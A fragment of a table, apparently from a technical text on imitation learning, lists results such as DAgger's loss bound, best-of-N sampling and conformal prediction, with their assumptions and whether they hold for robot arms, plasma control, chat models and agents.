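| Noisy demonstrations prevent exponential growth | System and policies are smooth, the expert's control is stable, and the clone observes the full state | Plausible for many arms, but not for the plasma with four sensors | No direct counterpart | No direct counterpart |
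| DAgger's loss grows in proportion to $H$ | Mistakes are recoverable, and an expert labels the learner's own states | Depends on the task and the cost of labels | A score often replaces the expert, which the theorem does not cover | As for chat models, and some actions are irreversible |
| Rounding costs at most order $H^2\varepsilon_q$ | The system is stable and the token policy is smooth | Needs checking for each VLA | Not needed, since tokens are the actions | Not needed for text commands |
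| Best-of-N sampling works with good coverage | The system can try again, and a checker recognises success | Mostly in simulation | Holds for proofs, code and other checkable answers | Holds if the harness can undo failed attempts |
| Conformal sets keep their hit rate | Calibration examples and new ones are exchangeable | Fails in a new home | Fails for new kinds of prompt | Fails for new kinds of task |
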